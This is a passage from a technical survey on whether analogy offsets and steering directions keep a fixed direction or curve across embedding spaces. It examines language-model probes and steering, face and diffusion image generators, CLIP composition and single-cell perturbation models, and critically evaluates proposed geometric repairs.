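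The turning alone doesn't prove that the hidden states lie on a curve. These probes had no constant term, and such probes can turn even when the data lie on a straight line. For example, if three states lie at (1, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3), and their probes have weights (−0.5, 1), (−2, 2) and (−4.5, 3), each state gets its highest score from its own probe. The first and second probes are 18° apart, and the second and third are 11° apart. Sarfati and colleagues make a related distinction between the shape of the data and the shape of the set of probes. Their illustration includes a curved surface on which all the probes point the same way. The evidence for a curve therefore comes mainly from the average hidden states and the steering test.

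They also steered with the probes. A straight step along the difference between the probes for 700 and 300 distorted the spread, much as before. Changing the direction gradually to follow the probes in between preserved the spread for means between 300 and 500, but not over the whole range.

In another test, which amounts to an analogy question, Sarfati and colleagues added the offset for a change in mean to the offset for a change in spread, both starting from a mean of 500 and a spread of 100. The result should have matched the hidden state for a list with both changes, but it didn't.

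This failure doesn't require curvature. For an exact normal distribution with mean μ and spread σ, the log-probability of x is

μx/σ² − x²/(2σ²) + constant

Raising the mean by 100 adds 100x/σ², which is four times as large for a spread of 50 as for a spread of 100. The two offsets for the mean point in the same direction but differ in length, so they can't be opposite sides of a parallelogram, even in a flat space.

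All these results concern lists of numbers. Sarfati and colleagues found similar curves in several other models, but they note that continuous quantities are harder to identify in ordinary language.

### Directions that stay the same across contexts

Some concepts seem to keep the same direction across contexts. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that the design of language models makes this likely. Attention heads and the output layer read hidden states through fixed matrices. If such a matrix has to extract a concept in every context, the relevant information must always lie in the same subspace. In the proof, a fixed list of weights w reads the concept from a hidden state h as w · h. Two states with the same reading can then differ only at right angles to w, and w doesn't depend on the context.

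As evidence, they compared the word for a concept with indirect descriptions of it, for example *France* with "the country of the Eiffel Tower". They measured the similarity in each attention head of LLaMA3-8B. The table gives the share of heads in which a word was closer to descriptions of its own concept than to descriptions of the other concepts.

| Type of concept | Share of heads |
|---|---|
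| Animals | 97.6% |
| Countries | 91.5% |
| Emotions | 89.6% |
| Cartoon characters | 86.0% |

A direction taken from the word *France* can therefore help to recognise France in a sentence that doesn't name it. But the measure only requires the word and the description to be closer in direction than the alternatives, not to point the same way. It also doesn't test whether adding the direction changes the output.

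The theorem also allows circles and other curves, because the fixed subspace can have more than one dimension. In Park and colleagues' terms, the theorem is about measurement, and it doesn't guarantee that the offsets are parallel.

Gupta and colleagues took 32,799 web page excerpts that ended in the name of a day, and swapped in each of the other six days. The hidden states for a given day were widely scattered, but mostly because the context moved all seven days together. Subtracting this shared movement reduced the scatter from 0.65 to 0.23 of the radius of the ring that the days form. The offset from Monday to Tuesday is therefore much the same in different sentences, although it differs from the offset from Thursday to Friday. Karkada and colleagues' theory predicts this when the day affects word counts independently of everything else.

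*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that information a model represents as factual at the start can later be represented as non-factual. Steering along the same direction can also have very different effects at different points, so a steering vector tested at the start of a conversation may not work later. The change mostly affects the topics of the conversation, while generic information tends to stay where it was. A statement can move from the factual side to the non-factual side while the direction stays fixed, so the change doesn't necessarily mean that the direction has rotated.

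### Why one steering vector works on some prompts and fails on others

A steering vector that works on one prompt may do nothing on the next. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, explain this unevenness without curvature, though it can look like a sign of it. They assume that every concept has one fixed direction, but that the directions overlap. Some overlap is unavoidable, because a space with d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions, and a model represents far more than d concepts.

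When the answer to a prompt should express a concept such as C++ programming, the ideal change to the model's hidden state is the difference between the current state and one that would lead to a fluent answer about C++. Gao and colleagues call this difference the central axis. It combines the target concept with the other concepts a fluent answer needs, and the parts of these concepts at right angles to the axis cancel out.

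A steering vector is usually an average over many prompts, so it differs somewhat from the axis of any particular prompt. The effect of steering depends on the direction of that difference. Suppose the target concept contributes (0.5, 0.5) and the other concepts contribute (0.5, −0.5), so the axis is their sum, (1, 0).

| Steering vector | Angle from the axis | Amount of target concept | Amount of other concepts |
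|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.3) | 17° | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| (1, −0.3) | 17° | 0.7 | 1.3 |

The two vectors are equally close to the axis, but the first contains almost twice as much of the target concept. Gao and colleagues call the favourable directions around the axis "sensitive sectors". The axis and its surroundings form the cylinder in the name. Different mixtures of concepts can produce the same axis, so the axis alone isn't enough to predict where the sensitive sectors are.

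The account was tested on 100 concepts in two models, Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat. When the part of the steering vector at right angles to the axis was shrunk, the concept appeared only at higher steering strengths, but the text also stayed coherent for longer. As the account predicts, pairs of prompts with similar axes were no more likely than other pairs to respond at similar strengths (a correlation of −0.034).

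The second result is weak support, since noisy measurements or curved hidden states could also produce a correlation near zero. The cylinder itself isn't evidence, because any vector can be split into a part along an axis and a part perpendicular to it. The theoretical result is more useful. Even if every concept had a fixed direction, one steering vector could still work on some prompts and fail on others, so uneven steering isn't enough to show that a model's hidden states are curved.

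### Which concepts have a fixed direction?

The division between fixed and turning offsets is broadly the one that word counts predict.

| Kind of concept | Example | Does one fixed vector work? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no attribute | Masculine or feminine | Often |
| One-to-one pairing | Country and capital | Often, after filtering |
| Named category | France, or an emotion | It helps to identify the concept; less tested as an offset |
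| Cycle | Day or month | No |
| Quantity with a wide range | Characters so far in a line | Only over short distances |
| Relation that reverses itself | Opposites | No |

Hidden states can represent some quantities without strong curvature. In the late layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the representation of the number of characters left on a line curves only moderately. Gupta and colleagues could shift the predicted hour by moving hidden states along a straight line between early and late hours.

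The arrangement can also depend on the task. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) gave models short texts about people and dates, and tested which shape best matched the distances between the hidden states. A circle fitted the dates best when the question was who had done something first, but separate clusters fitted better when it was who had been born in a particular season. The scores for different shapes were often close, so the researchers repeated the comparison on many splits of the data. A direction for "later in the year" that a researcher finds with one kind of question may therefore not exist in the same form when the model answers another.

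## Do image and cell embeddings behave the same way?

Word embeddings and language models both learn from text, so offsets that change direction across the space might be peculiar to language. Image generators are a useful comparison because they can draw a picture from any vector, including the result of an analogy. This avoids the nearest-neighbour search, which can hide a bad offset by returning the closest existing item.

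### Averaging faces

Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, tried the king–queen arithmetic on faces. A generative adversarial network has a generator, which turns a random vector into an image, and a second network, which learns to tell those images from real photographs. Radford and colleagues took vectors that produced smiling women, subtracted vectors for women with neutral expressions, and added vectors for neutral men. The generator turned the result into an image of a smiling man. The same arithmetic on the pixels gave a noisy overlap, because the faces didn't line up.

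The results were unstable with one example per concept, but averaging three examples made them consistent. The paper doesn't explain why, but statistics suggest a possible reason. If each of the 100 numbers in a vector is drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, the vector's typical length is 5.8. Adding and subtracting three unrelated vectors adds their variances, so the result has a length of about 10, and a third of its numbers fall outside the range used to train the generator. An average of three vectors has a third of the variance of a single vector, so combining three such averages brings the length back to 5.8, with only about 8% of the numbers out of range.

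Averaging also reduces differences in hair, lighting and background, which would otherwise be added along with the smile. Both effects occur in a flat space, so the need for averaging is not evidence of curvature.

Radford and colleagues also made a "turn" vector from averages of four faces looking left and four looking right. Adding fractions of it to random faces turned their heads reliably. Although pose is continuous, its offsets may not change direction as they do for the months, because turning from left to right covers only part of a circle, and a short stretch of a curve is nearly straight. The evidence consists only of example pictures, with no score.

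### Local directions in a face generator

StyleGAN2, a later generator, first uses a "mapping network" to turn its random input z into an intermediate vector w of 512 numbers. The rest of the model generates the image from w, and people usually edit the images by changing w. *Do Not Escape From the Manifold* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2021) tests whether the same editing directions work for every w.

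For a given z, they computed the Jacobian of the mapping network, a table of how fast each number in w changes as each number in z changes. Singular value decomposition of this table gives the directions in which w moves furthest for a small step in z. Principal component analysis would find the same directions in a tiny neighbourhood of w, but computing them from the network's equations avoids the sampling noise that affects probes fitted to 100 satellite embeddings.

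Choi and colleagues took the k leading directions at two points and computed the k angles between the two subspaces. They combined the angles into one distance:

distance = √(θ₁² + θ₂² + … + θₖ²)

This number can be the same for very different pairs of subspaces. Two ten-dimensional subspaces are 1.57 apart if they share nine directions and their tenth directions are at right angles, but also if all ten angles between them are 28°. A second measure, the sine of the largest angle, distinguishes the two cases because it is 1 in the first and 0.48 in the second.

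They plotted both measures for a range of k values. The combined distance gave the following order, from most to least similar.

| Order | Subspaces compared |
|---|---|
| 1 | Two points whose inputs are 0.1 apart |
| 2 | A point and GANSpace, the principal components of w over the whole space |
| 3 | A point and SeFa, directions taken from the generator's weights |
| 4 | Two random points |
| 5 | Two random subspaces |

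On the second measure, the third and fourth comparisons swap places. The leading directions therefore differ much more between random points than between close ones, but some agreement remains across the whole space. When Choi and colleagues moved the close inputs further apart, to a distance of up to 0.5, the distance between the subspaces grew steadily. Two random inputs are typically about 32 apart, so the experiment covers only the beginning of the change.

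The steady growth and the exact calculation make noise an unlikely explanation. Uneven stretching is harder to rule out. If a flat rubber sheet is stretched sideways at one end and lengthways at the other, the direction of greatest stretch turns by 90° along the sheet, even though the sheet stays flat. The mapping network could do something similar within its 512 dimensions. Choi and colleagues keep only the leading directions because w barely moves in most of the others, so their tangent spaces depend on how much the network stretches each direction.

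The turning affects editing in either case. Moving w a distance of 12 along the global GANSpace or SeFa directions badly distorted the faces. Local directions preserved the faces much better over the same distance, and recomputing the direction along the way made the changes more stable still. A GANSpace direction for glasses also raised the person's head. For small edits, however, the global directions still produced good images.

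### A nearly flat surface of faces

*The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (Shao, Kumar and Fletcher, 2017) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Shao and colleagues trained two variational autoencoders, one on photographs of celebrities and the other on images of house numbers. A variational autoencoder compresses each image into a short latent vector and reconstructs the image from it. Each latent vector had 32 numbers, so the images each model could generate formed a 32-dimensional surface in the space of all possible pixel values.

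To find a geodesic between two images, researchers divided the path into ten steps and adjusted the points in between to minimise the squared differences between successive images. On an artificial saddle-shaped surface, the geodesic was about 35% shorter than the path traced by a straight line through the latent space. For real images, the reduction was much smaller.

They also computed the geodesic distances between 400 faces and tested whether points in a flat space could have the same distances. An exact match was impossible, but the discrepancies were very small. They then compared latent vector arithmetic with a version that used parallel transport. The two methods produced almost the same pictures when used to open a mouth or change black hair to blond.

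One of their scores is less reassuring than it looks. They divided the 400 faces into four groups by hair colour and open or closed mouth, and computed

score = 1 − (squared distances within groups) / (all squared distances)

Geodesic distances scored 0.778 and straight latent distances 0.764. With four groups of 100, about a quarter of all pairs belong to the same group, so distances unrelated to the groups would score about 0.752. The geodesic score is 0.026 above that baseline, about twice the straight score's margin of 0.012. For the house numbers, the baseline is 0.9018 and the scores are 0.9025 and 0.9021, so neither kind of distance separates the digits. These scores are therefore weak evidence about flatness, and comparing path lengths with distances gives better evidence.

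The two studies are compatible. Shao and colleagues measured intrinsic curvature, which is zero for a rolled-up sheet of paper even though its tangent spaces turn. They also did their arithmetic in the latent coordinates. If those coordinates follow the surface, like a grid drawn on the paper, adding an offset works however much the surface bends in pixel space. Choi and colleagues studied how the leading directions turn within the space where people make edits. The studies also used different models, and Shao and colleagues warn that they tested only one type of network on two sets of images.

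### Carrying an edit from one image to another

Diffusion models, which came later, generate an image by removing noise in many steps, from pure noise at time T to a finished picture at time 0. In *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023) tested whether an edit found for one image also works on another. They again used singular value decomposition of a Jacobian, this time to find the changes to the noisy image that most affected the features in the middle of the network, and kept the 50 leading directions. Some of these changed a person's age or expression.

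To reuse a direction on a second image, they converted it into a change in the features, projected it onto the second image's 50 leading feature directions, and converted it back. This gave consistent edits at time T but unsatisfactory ones at 0.6T, when the image had taken shape. The tangent spaces of 15 different images were also most alike at time T and moved apart as the noise disappeared, so edits transferred better when the measured directions were more alike.

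Early edits change coarse properties, such as age or species, and later ones change details, such as the colour of a nose. This pattern resembles the one for word embeddings, where broad contrasts are easier to transfer than fine ones, but it doesn't hold for every diffusion model. In Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, edits at time T often caused sudden, drastic changes.

Part of the failure at 0.6T may come from how they carried the direction. They call it parallel transport, but they projected the direction only once, assuming that the feature space is flat. The images may still lie on a curved surface within that space. On the circle of months, projecting January's "one month later" direction onto the tangent at March halves its length. At April the projection is zero, and at July it points backwards through the calendar. Shao and colleagues instead projected in small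 steps along the path and restored the length after each step, which would keep the direction pointing forwards.

Other failures have nothing to do with curvature. Editing a woman's face to add a beard also turned her into a man. Park, Kwon and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which women seldom have beards. The "beard" direction also captured maleness, which is correlated with beards, just as a rainfall probe may also capture elevation.

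### Attributes and objects on a sphere

OpenAI's CLIP model maps images and their captions into a shared embedding space. Researchers compare these embeddings by cosine similarity, which ignores length, so they can scale them all to length 1. This puts the embeddings on a sphere, as with the satellite embeddings.

A common test is to recognise new combinations, such as a sliced banana after seeing sliced bread and whole bananas. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera and colleagues, 2023) found that CLIP's phrase embeddings are close to sums of one vector per concept. *Not Only Text* (Berasi, Farina and colleagues, 2025) argues that straight addition isn't enough for images and replaces it with a geodesic version.

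One method finds the mean of the image embeddings on the sphere and maps every embedding onto the tangent space there, keeping its direction and distance from the mean. It averages the mapped embeddings of sliced things to get a vector for *sliced*, and those of bananas to get a vector for *banana*. It then adds the two vectors and maps the sum back onto the sphere. This identified new combinations better than ordinary vector addition did.

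The sphere itself probably doesn't distort the embeddings much. Images in UT-Zappos, a collection of shoe photographs, lie 28° from the mean on average. In MIT-States, which covers everyday objects in various conditions, the average is 45°. If we project a point straight onto the tangent space instead of preserving its distance along the sphere, a distance of θ radians becomes sin θ. This shortens the distance by 4% for the typical shoe and 10% for the typical everyday object. Only the most distant images, at 80°, have their distance shortened by as much as 30%.

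The supplement to *Not Only Text* reports a larger effect for MERU, a similar model whose embeddings lie in hyperbolic space. The table gives the accuracy on combinations not seen in training.

| Method | Shoes | Everyday objects |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the image with a text description | 16.0% | 27.0% |
| Straight addition | 21.8% | 19.1% |
| Geodesic composition | 40.3% | 25.3% |

Geodesic composition clearly beats straight addition here, though text descriptions do slightly better on everyday objects. A straight sum of hyperbolic embeddings generally does not lie on the surface where the model compares them, so addition can fail even if the direction for *sliced* is the same for every object.

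In a follow-up, *Compositionality with Primitives*, Vaish, Dashti and colleagues (2026) tested whether composition is needed at all. They scored each image separately for the attribute and the object, then added the two scores. They compared this with geodesic composition in models whose embedding spaces have different shapes, including DINOv2, whose embeddings they treat as flat. The figures below are harmonic means, in per cent, of the accuracy on familiar and new combinations. They are low because any attribute could go with any object.

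| Model | Shape | Everyday objects, composed | Everyday objects, separate | Shoes, composed | Shoes, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Flat | 6.6 | 8.2 | 12.1 | 3.2 |
| CLIP-B | Sphere | 4.8 | 6.6 | 10.8 | 9.0 |
| MERU-B | Hyperbolic | 3.6 | 6.6 | 10.4 | 9.0 |

In all three shapes of space, separate scores did better on everyday objects and worse on shoes, so curvature can't be the main reason for either result. In a flat space, a dot product with a sum splits into separate terms, as in 3CosAdd, so the two methods differ only in how they treat the mean and the lengths of the vectors. CLIP-B and MERU-B, which share the same image network and training data, have almost identical separate scores on everyday objects.

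Vaish and colleagues say the exception for shoes occurs because the embeddings are close together. After they rescaled the embeddings to spread them out, separate scoring with averages computed on the surface itself had the highest harmonic mean in all five models they tested.

Curvature may matter more in another of their tests, in which a model has to tell land birds from water birds whatever the background. MERU-B's accuracy on the hardest group of images was 39.0% with averages taken in the tangent space and 62.6% with averages taken on the surface. CLIP-B reached 64.4% with both methods. These results are consistent with flattening a hyperbolic space reducing accuracy, but the two methods also use different similarity scores, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of curvature.

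### One offset for every cell

Biologists use the same arithmetic to predict how cells will respond to a treatment. Single-cell RNA sequencing measures the activity of thousands of genes in each cell. A typical question is "untreated T cell is to treated T cell as untreated monocyte is to what?", where T cells and monocytes are two kinds of immune cell. *Enhancing scientific discoveries in molecular biology with deep generative models* connects this arithmetic to the face experiments of Radford and colleagues and points out that the arithmetic has no theoretical guarantees.

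The standard method is scGen, by Mohammad Lotfollahi and colleagues. *Adaptive resampling for improved machine learning in imbalanced single-cell datasets* describes how it works. A variational autoencoder gives every cell a latent vector, and δ is the average shift from untreated to treated cells. For a new cell,

treated cell = untreated cell + δ

and the decoder converts the result into gene activity.

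Using a single offset assumes that all cells shift by the same amount in the latent space, but their genes can still change by different amounts. Suppose the decoder computes a gene's activity as e raised to the power of a latent number. Adding 0.69 to that number then doubles the activity, from 10 to 20 in one cell type and from 100 to 200 in another. A nonlinear decoder can therefore handle some differences between cell types with a single offset.

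*MichiGAN*, which presents a later model of the same kind, reports that the scGen paper applied its model to stimulated immune cells, infected gut cells, and predictions for one species from another, but did not demonstrate it on drug treatments. The arithmetic should work best when cell types respond in the same way but start from different states.

The response to interferon, a protein that triggers defences against viruses, partly fits this description. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* describes a response with the same direction across cell types but a size specific to each. One offset can't fit that pattern exactly, even in a flat space. If T cells shift by (2, 0) and monocytes by (4, 0), the average offset is (3, 0), which is 50% too large for T cells and 25% too small for monocytes. Scaling the offset for each cell type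 removes the error without rotation. In the paper, a method that uses this structure without a neural network did at least as well as deep models on four data sets. This makes differences in size a more likely source of error than curvature, at least for responses of this kind.

More complex models have also improved on scGen. *scVAEDer*, which combines a variational autoencoder with a diffusion model, did so on about 13,600 blood cells, roughly half of them treated with interferon. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual average gene activity, which is lenient because most of the variation is between genes that are always active and genes that are nearly silent. If the response adds only 5% to that variation and is independent of it, predicting no change gives a correlation of 0.98. We therefore can't tell from a higher correlation whether the new model corrected the direction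 of the offset, its size or something else.

Other successors replace the single offset with shifts that can differ between cells. *What Do Single-Cell Models Already Know About Perturbations?* lists methods based on gene regulatory networks and on optimal transport, which matches untreated cells with treated ones so that the total change is as small as possible. The matching is necessary because sequencing destroys the cell, so nobody can measure the same cell before and after treatment or know its true offset.

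Researchers could separate curvature from biology by comparing each cell type's average response in the measured genes, before any model compresses them. If monocytes switch on genes that T cells don't, their offsets should differ, and a method that forced them to agree would be wrong. If the gene responses match but the latent offsets differ, the embedding has introduced the difference by bending the space or stretching it unevenly.

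### How strong is the evidence in each case?

The StyleGAN2 and diffusion studies provide the best evidence that directions change from point to point, because they compared directions at many points and computed them from the networks. Neither study rules out a flat space that is stretched unevenly.

| Case | How far the offset or direction was carried | Directions compared between places? | Flat explanation ruled out? |
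|---|---|---|---|
| Face arithmetic | Between unrelated faces | No | No; noise explains the need for averaging |
| StyleGAN2 | Across the whole space | Yes | Noise is unlikely, but stretching remains possible |
| Autoencoder faces | From group averages to individual faces | Indirectly, through the resulting pictures | Not needed; the surface was nearly flat |
| Diffusion models | Between images | Yes | No; stretching and the single projection remain possible |
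| CLIP and MERU | Typically 28° to 45° from the mean in CLIP | Only through accuracy | No; the scoring method also matters |
| scGen | Between cell types or species | For interferon, a shared direction but different sizes | No; real differences in response may be enough |

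## Can the arithmetic be repaired for a curved space?

Researchers have tried to repair the arithmetic in four ways: carrying the offset along the surface, matching the midpoints of two geodesics, rotating embeddings into a common frame, and fitting a curve and following it. Following a curve gives the clearest gains on trained models, but it also needs the most information in advance, and some of its advantage may come from that information rather than the geometry.

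### Carrying the offset along the surface

The most direct repair uses parallel transport to move the geodesic step from a to b so that it starts at c. On the circle of months, this turns the step from January to February into a step from July to August. The method requires a description of the surface's geometry.

Leimeister and Wilson avoided this problem by choosing the surface before training. They used hyperbolic space, where a circle of radius r has a circumference of 2π sinh(r), compared with 2πr on a flat surface. At a radius of 1, the circumferences are 7.4 and 6.3, and at a radius of 5, they are 466 and 31. Tree-like hierarchies fit well in hyperbolic space because of this rapid growth.

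Each word is a point with coordinates (x, t), where x is an ordinary vector and t is one extra positive number that satisfies t² = 1 + x · x. The distance between two words is

distance = arccosh(t₁t₂ − x₁ · x₂)

Geodesics and parallel transport have similarly short formulas, so answering an analogy costs only a little more than addition does.

Transport in hyperbolic space beat addition in flat space by 1.6 percentage points in 20 dimensions, but lost by almost 19 points in 100 dimensions. In five dimensions, both methods answered less than 1% of the questions correctly.

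A model trained in a curved space might place its embeddings so close together that the space around them is almost flat. Here the curvature evidently did matter, because the two orders of transport gave very different scores. In flat space, both orders would lead to the same point.

The hyperbolic vectors' poor performance in 100 dimensions is harder to explain. They captured word similarity almost as well as the flat vectors did. On 3,000 word pairs, their similarities correlated with human ratings at 0.72, compared with 0.75 for the flat vectors. The gap was much wider on analogies, so the problem seems to lie in the offsets or the transport.

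One possible explanation is the number of vectors learned for each word, which has nothing to do with curvature. Skip-gram normally learns two, one for when the word is in the centre of the window and one for when it is a neighbour. Leimeister and Wilson kept two in the flat model but used a single vector for both roles in the hyperbolic model, because this did better in informal trials. With a single vector, training pulls *king* towards words that occur beside it as well as words that occur in similar places. Testing a flat model with single vectors would show how much this matters. The comparison also lacks a test of plain addition on the hyperbolic vectors, so it doesn't show whether transport works better on them.

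Even perfect transport fixes only the failures caused by curvature. It wouldn't help with "one kilometre nearer the centre" on a flat map of a town, where the direction depends on the starting point.

### Matching midpoints

Transport on a curved surface gives two answers, depending on which side of the figure the program carries. Murena and Hartmann get a single answer by looking at the diagonals. In a flat parallelogram, the diagonal from a to d and the one from b to c cross at their midpoints:

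(a + d)/2 = (b + c)/2

Solving for d gives b + c − a, the usual rule. On a curved surface, Murena and Hartmann replace the diagonals with geodesics and still require them to share a midpoint. To find d, a program computes the midpoint of the geodesic from b to c, then extends the geodesic from a to that midpoint by its own length. Swapping b and c doesn't change d, because the midpoint stays the same.

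For a sphere of radius 1, the rule becomes

d = w(b + c) − a, where w = (a · b + a · c) / (1 + b · c)

Take the earlier example, with a = (1, 0, 0), b = (0.866, 0, 0.5) and c = (0, 1, 0). Here a · b is 0.866 and the other two products are zero, so w is 0.866 and

d = 0.866 × (0.866, 1, 0.5) − (1, 0, 0) = (−0.25, 0.866, 0.433)

This point is as far from c as b is from a (30°), and as far from b as c is from a (90°), so both pairs of opposite sides are equal, which transport could not achieve.

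The midpoint rule treats b and c symmetrically, but it can change the direction of the step. In this example, the step from a to b runs due north, while the step from c to d runs 30° east of north. If the relation is "go 30° north", carrying the step from a to b over to c gives the exact answer, and the midpoint rule is off by 15°. The rule therefore suits relations in which b and c play equal parts. It also fails when b and c are opposite points on a sphere, because they then have a whole circle of midpoints, which can lead to different answers.

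The formula also shows how little the rule changes on a sphere. With w = 1, it is 3CosAdd. If all candidate embeddings have length 1, the midpoint rule picks the x with the highest value of

w cos(x, b) + w cos(x, c) − cos(x, a)

Suppose the cosine similarity is 0.6 between a and b, 0.5 between a and c, and 0.4 between b and c. Then w is 0.79, so the search penalises similarity to a somewhat more than 3CosAdd does. For word vectors or satellite embeddings scaled to length 1, the repair only requires a new weight for each question. This would be very easy to try, but Murena and Hartmann report no test on learned embeddings.

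They tested the rule on film ratings. The rule starts with the distributions of one-to-five-star ratings that one group of people gave to two kinds of film, and the distribution that a second group gave to one of those kinds. It then predicts the distribution of the second group's ratings for the other kind. They compared a curved version, which uses square roots to place the distributions on a sphere, with a flat version, which adds and subtracts logarithms. The table shows the average error (the Jensen–Shannon divergence, multiplied by 1,000) in three of their six tests.

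| Groups and films | Average for the kind of film | Group and film averages combined | Curved midpoint rule | Flat midpoint rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, genre | 1.32 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Age and gender, genre | 1.73 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Occupation, genre and decade | 7.38 | 8.14 | 7.35 | 7.38 |

The curved version had the lowest error in five of the six tests, but the flat version was nearly as accurate. Taking logarithms and then adding gave nearly all of the benefit. The same operation produces parallelograms in the theory of word counts.

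Murena and Hartmann also prove that, in two or more dimensions, any four different points form a perfect analogy under some way of measuring distance. A method that can learn any geometry can therefore fit any single example, so it must be tested on analogies that weren't used to train it.

### Rotating sentences into a common frame

In *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, Freenor and Alvarez (2025) tried to repair the arithmetic for sentence embeddings. They looked for one operation that would turn the embedding of any sentence into that of its negation, and similar operations for making a sentence conditional or more polite. Their method, RISE, treats the embeddings as points on a sphere and works in three steps.

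1. For each example, such as "The shop opens at nine" and "The shop doesn't open at nine", find the direction and length of the geodesic from the original to the changed sentence.
2. Rotate the sphere so that the original lands on a fixed reference point, apply the same rotation to the direction, and average the results over all the examples.
3. For a new sentence, rotate the average back from the reference point to that sentence and follow the geodesic.

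They generated 1,000 sentence pairs for each change in each of seven languages, including English, Spanish, Tamil and Zulu, and used three embedding models. They scored each prediction by its cosine with the embedding of the correct sentence. Across all pairings of training and test languages, the average scores were 0.79 for negation, 0.78 for conditionals and 0.76 for politeness. They also moved the learned operations from one model to another by fitting a statistical map between the two spaces. After this transfer, the scores were 0.80 to 0.82 for English and 0.63 to 0.66 for Zulu.

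The comparison with other methods shows how much the rotation contributes. BLiMP contains pairs of English sentences that differ in a small point of grammar, and SICK contains pairs of sentences that are related in meaning.

| Method | BLiMP | SICK | Across languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.74–0.89 |
| Average displacement on the sphere | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.72–0.91 |
| One fixed rotation | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.25–0.62 |

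The average displacement, which skips the reference point, did as well as RISE. So the rotation into a common frame adds almost nothing.

Freenor and Alvarez conclude that methods for curved spaces beat linear ones, and they count the fixed rotation as linear. But a rotation also keeps every embedding on the sphere, so its failure is weak evidence about curvature. Overfitting is a simpler explanation, because in 1,024 dimensions a rotation has 523,776 adjustable numbers, while an average displacement has about a thousand. Fitting the rotation can therefore capture many peculiarities of the training language that don't carry over to another.

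The comparison omits plain addition, the obvious alternative. Plain addition might do just as well, because parallel transport on a sphere with so many dimensions turns most directions very little. In 1,024 dimensions, transport between two embeddings at right angles turns a random direction by only about 2.5°. The turn would be larger for real sentences, which vary in fewer dimensions.

Another missing baseline is to use the original sentence's embedding, unchanged, as the prediction. A sentence and its negation share most of their words, so their embeddings may have a high cosine similarity. Freenor and Alvarez compare RISE only with random predictions, which are much easier to beat. They also don't test whether the correct sentence is the nearest one to the prediction. A cosine of 0.79 corresponds to an angle of 38°, so other sentences, including the original, could be closer.

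The method also wouldn't fix the arithmetic for months. Suppose the months form a circle on the sphere, and the reference point lies at right angles to the circle's plane, as an arbitrary point nearly does in a thousand dimensions. Rotating January to the reference point leaves its "one month later" direction unchanged, because that direction is at right angles to both January and the reference point. The same is true of every other month, so the twelve directions still point all the way round the circle and average to zero. One fixed rotation would move all twelve months correctly, although that method did worst across languages.

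### Following a curve in a language model

In steering, the target is often known, and the problem is reaching it without distorting everything else. Sarfati and colleagues found, using lists of numbers, that a straight path through the hidden states can widen a predicted distribution when it was meant to shift only the mean. Three recent methods follow curved paths instead. Wurgaft and colleagues draw a curve through known points. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, use the model's outputs to learn a new measure of distance. *Curveball Steering* adds products of coordinates to the hidden states, so that a straight path in the enlarged space becomes a curve in the original one.

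| Method | Models | What the user must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Wurgaft and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | The correct answer to each prompt, the order of the answers, and whether they form a cycle |
| Oozeer and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | A list of possible answers |
| *Curveball Steering* | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, Phi 3.5 mini | Thousands of examples with and without a trait |

Wurgaft and colleagues used questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What is four months after January?" They averaged the hidden states for each answer, reduced them to 64 dimensions and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. To steer from one answer to another, they moved the hidden state along the curve in 50 steps.

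This restores a kind of vector arithmetic. If January is at position 1 on the curve, February at 2 and so on, then "one month later" means adding 1 to the position, whatever the starting month. But someone has to put the months in order before the method can draw the curve, so the method can't be used to find out that August follows July.

They scored each path by how far the model's outputs strayed from those it gives without steering. For probabilities p and q, the distance is

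−log(√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + …)

This is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. It is 0.35 when one set puts all the probability on Monday and the other splits it evenly between Monday and Tuesday. The table gives the total along the path, so lower is better.

| Task | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
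| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

On average, the curved path did 2.8 times better. The comparison is somewhat biased towards it, because the curve passes through averages of real hidden states and outputs that resemble real ones score higher. A test in the opposite direction is more convincing. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path through natural outputs and searched for hidden states that would produce it. The fitted curve matched these states better than a straight line did. For the months, R² was 0.75 for the curve and 0.32 for the line. For ages, the weakest case, it was 0.47 for the curve and 0.24 for the line.

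Another of their results is weaker than it looks. For letters and ages, distances along the curve of hidden states had a 0.999 correlation with distances along a similar curve of outputs. But both distances grow steadily as two items get further apart in the list, so almost any two smooth curves through the same ordered items would correlate highly.

The method also worked in two dimensions. Llama read sequences of words that followed a random walk on a hidden 5 × 5 grid, and its hidden states came to form a curved sheet. Moving along one axis of the sheet changed either the predicted row or the predicted column and left the other nearly unchanged. In a small video model of a car in a valley, a straight path between the representations of two car positions produced blurred pictures, while the curved path moved the car smoothly uphill.

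### A learned geometry

Because labels and an order aren't always available, Oozeer and colleagues trained a small network to turn each hidden state into a short code, so that the distance between two codes matches the difference between the model's outputs. A step that changes the output more is longer by this measure, and the program searches for the shortest path.

They repeated the four tasks and compared their method with a straight path and with a curve through labelled averages. They used the same kind of score as Wurgaft and colleagues, but the figures aren't on the same scale.

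| Task | Straight path | Labelled curve | Learned geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 |
| Months | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 |
| Letters | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| Ages | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 |

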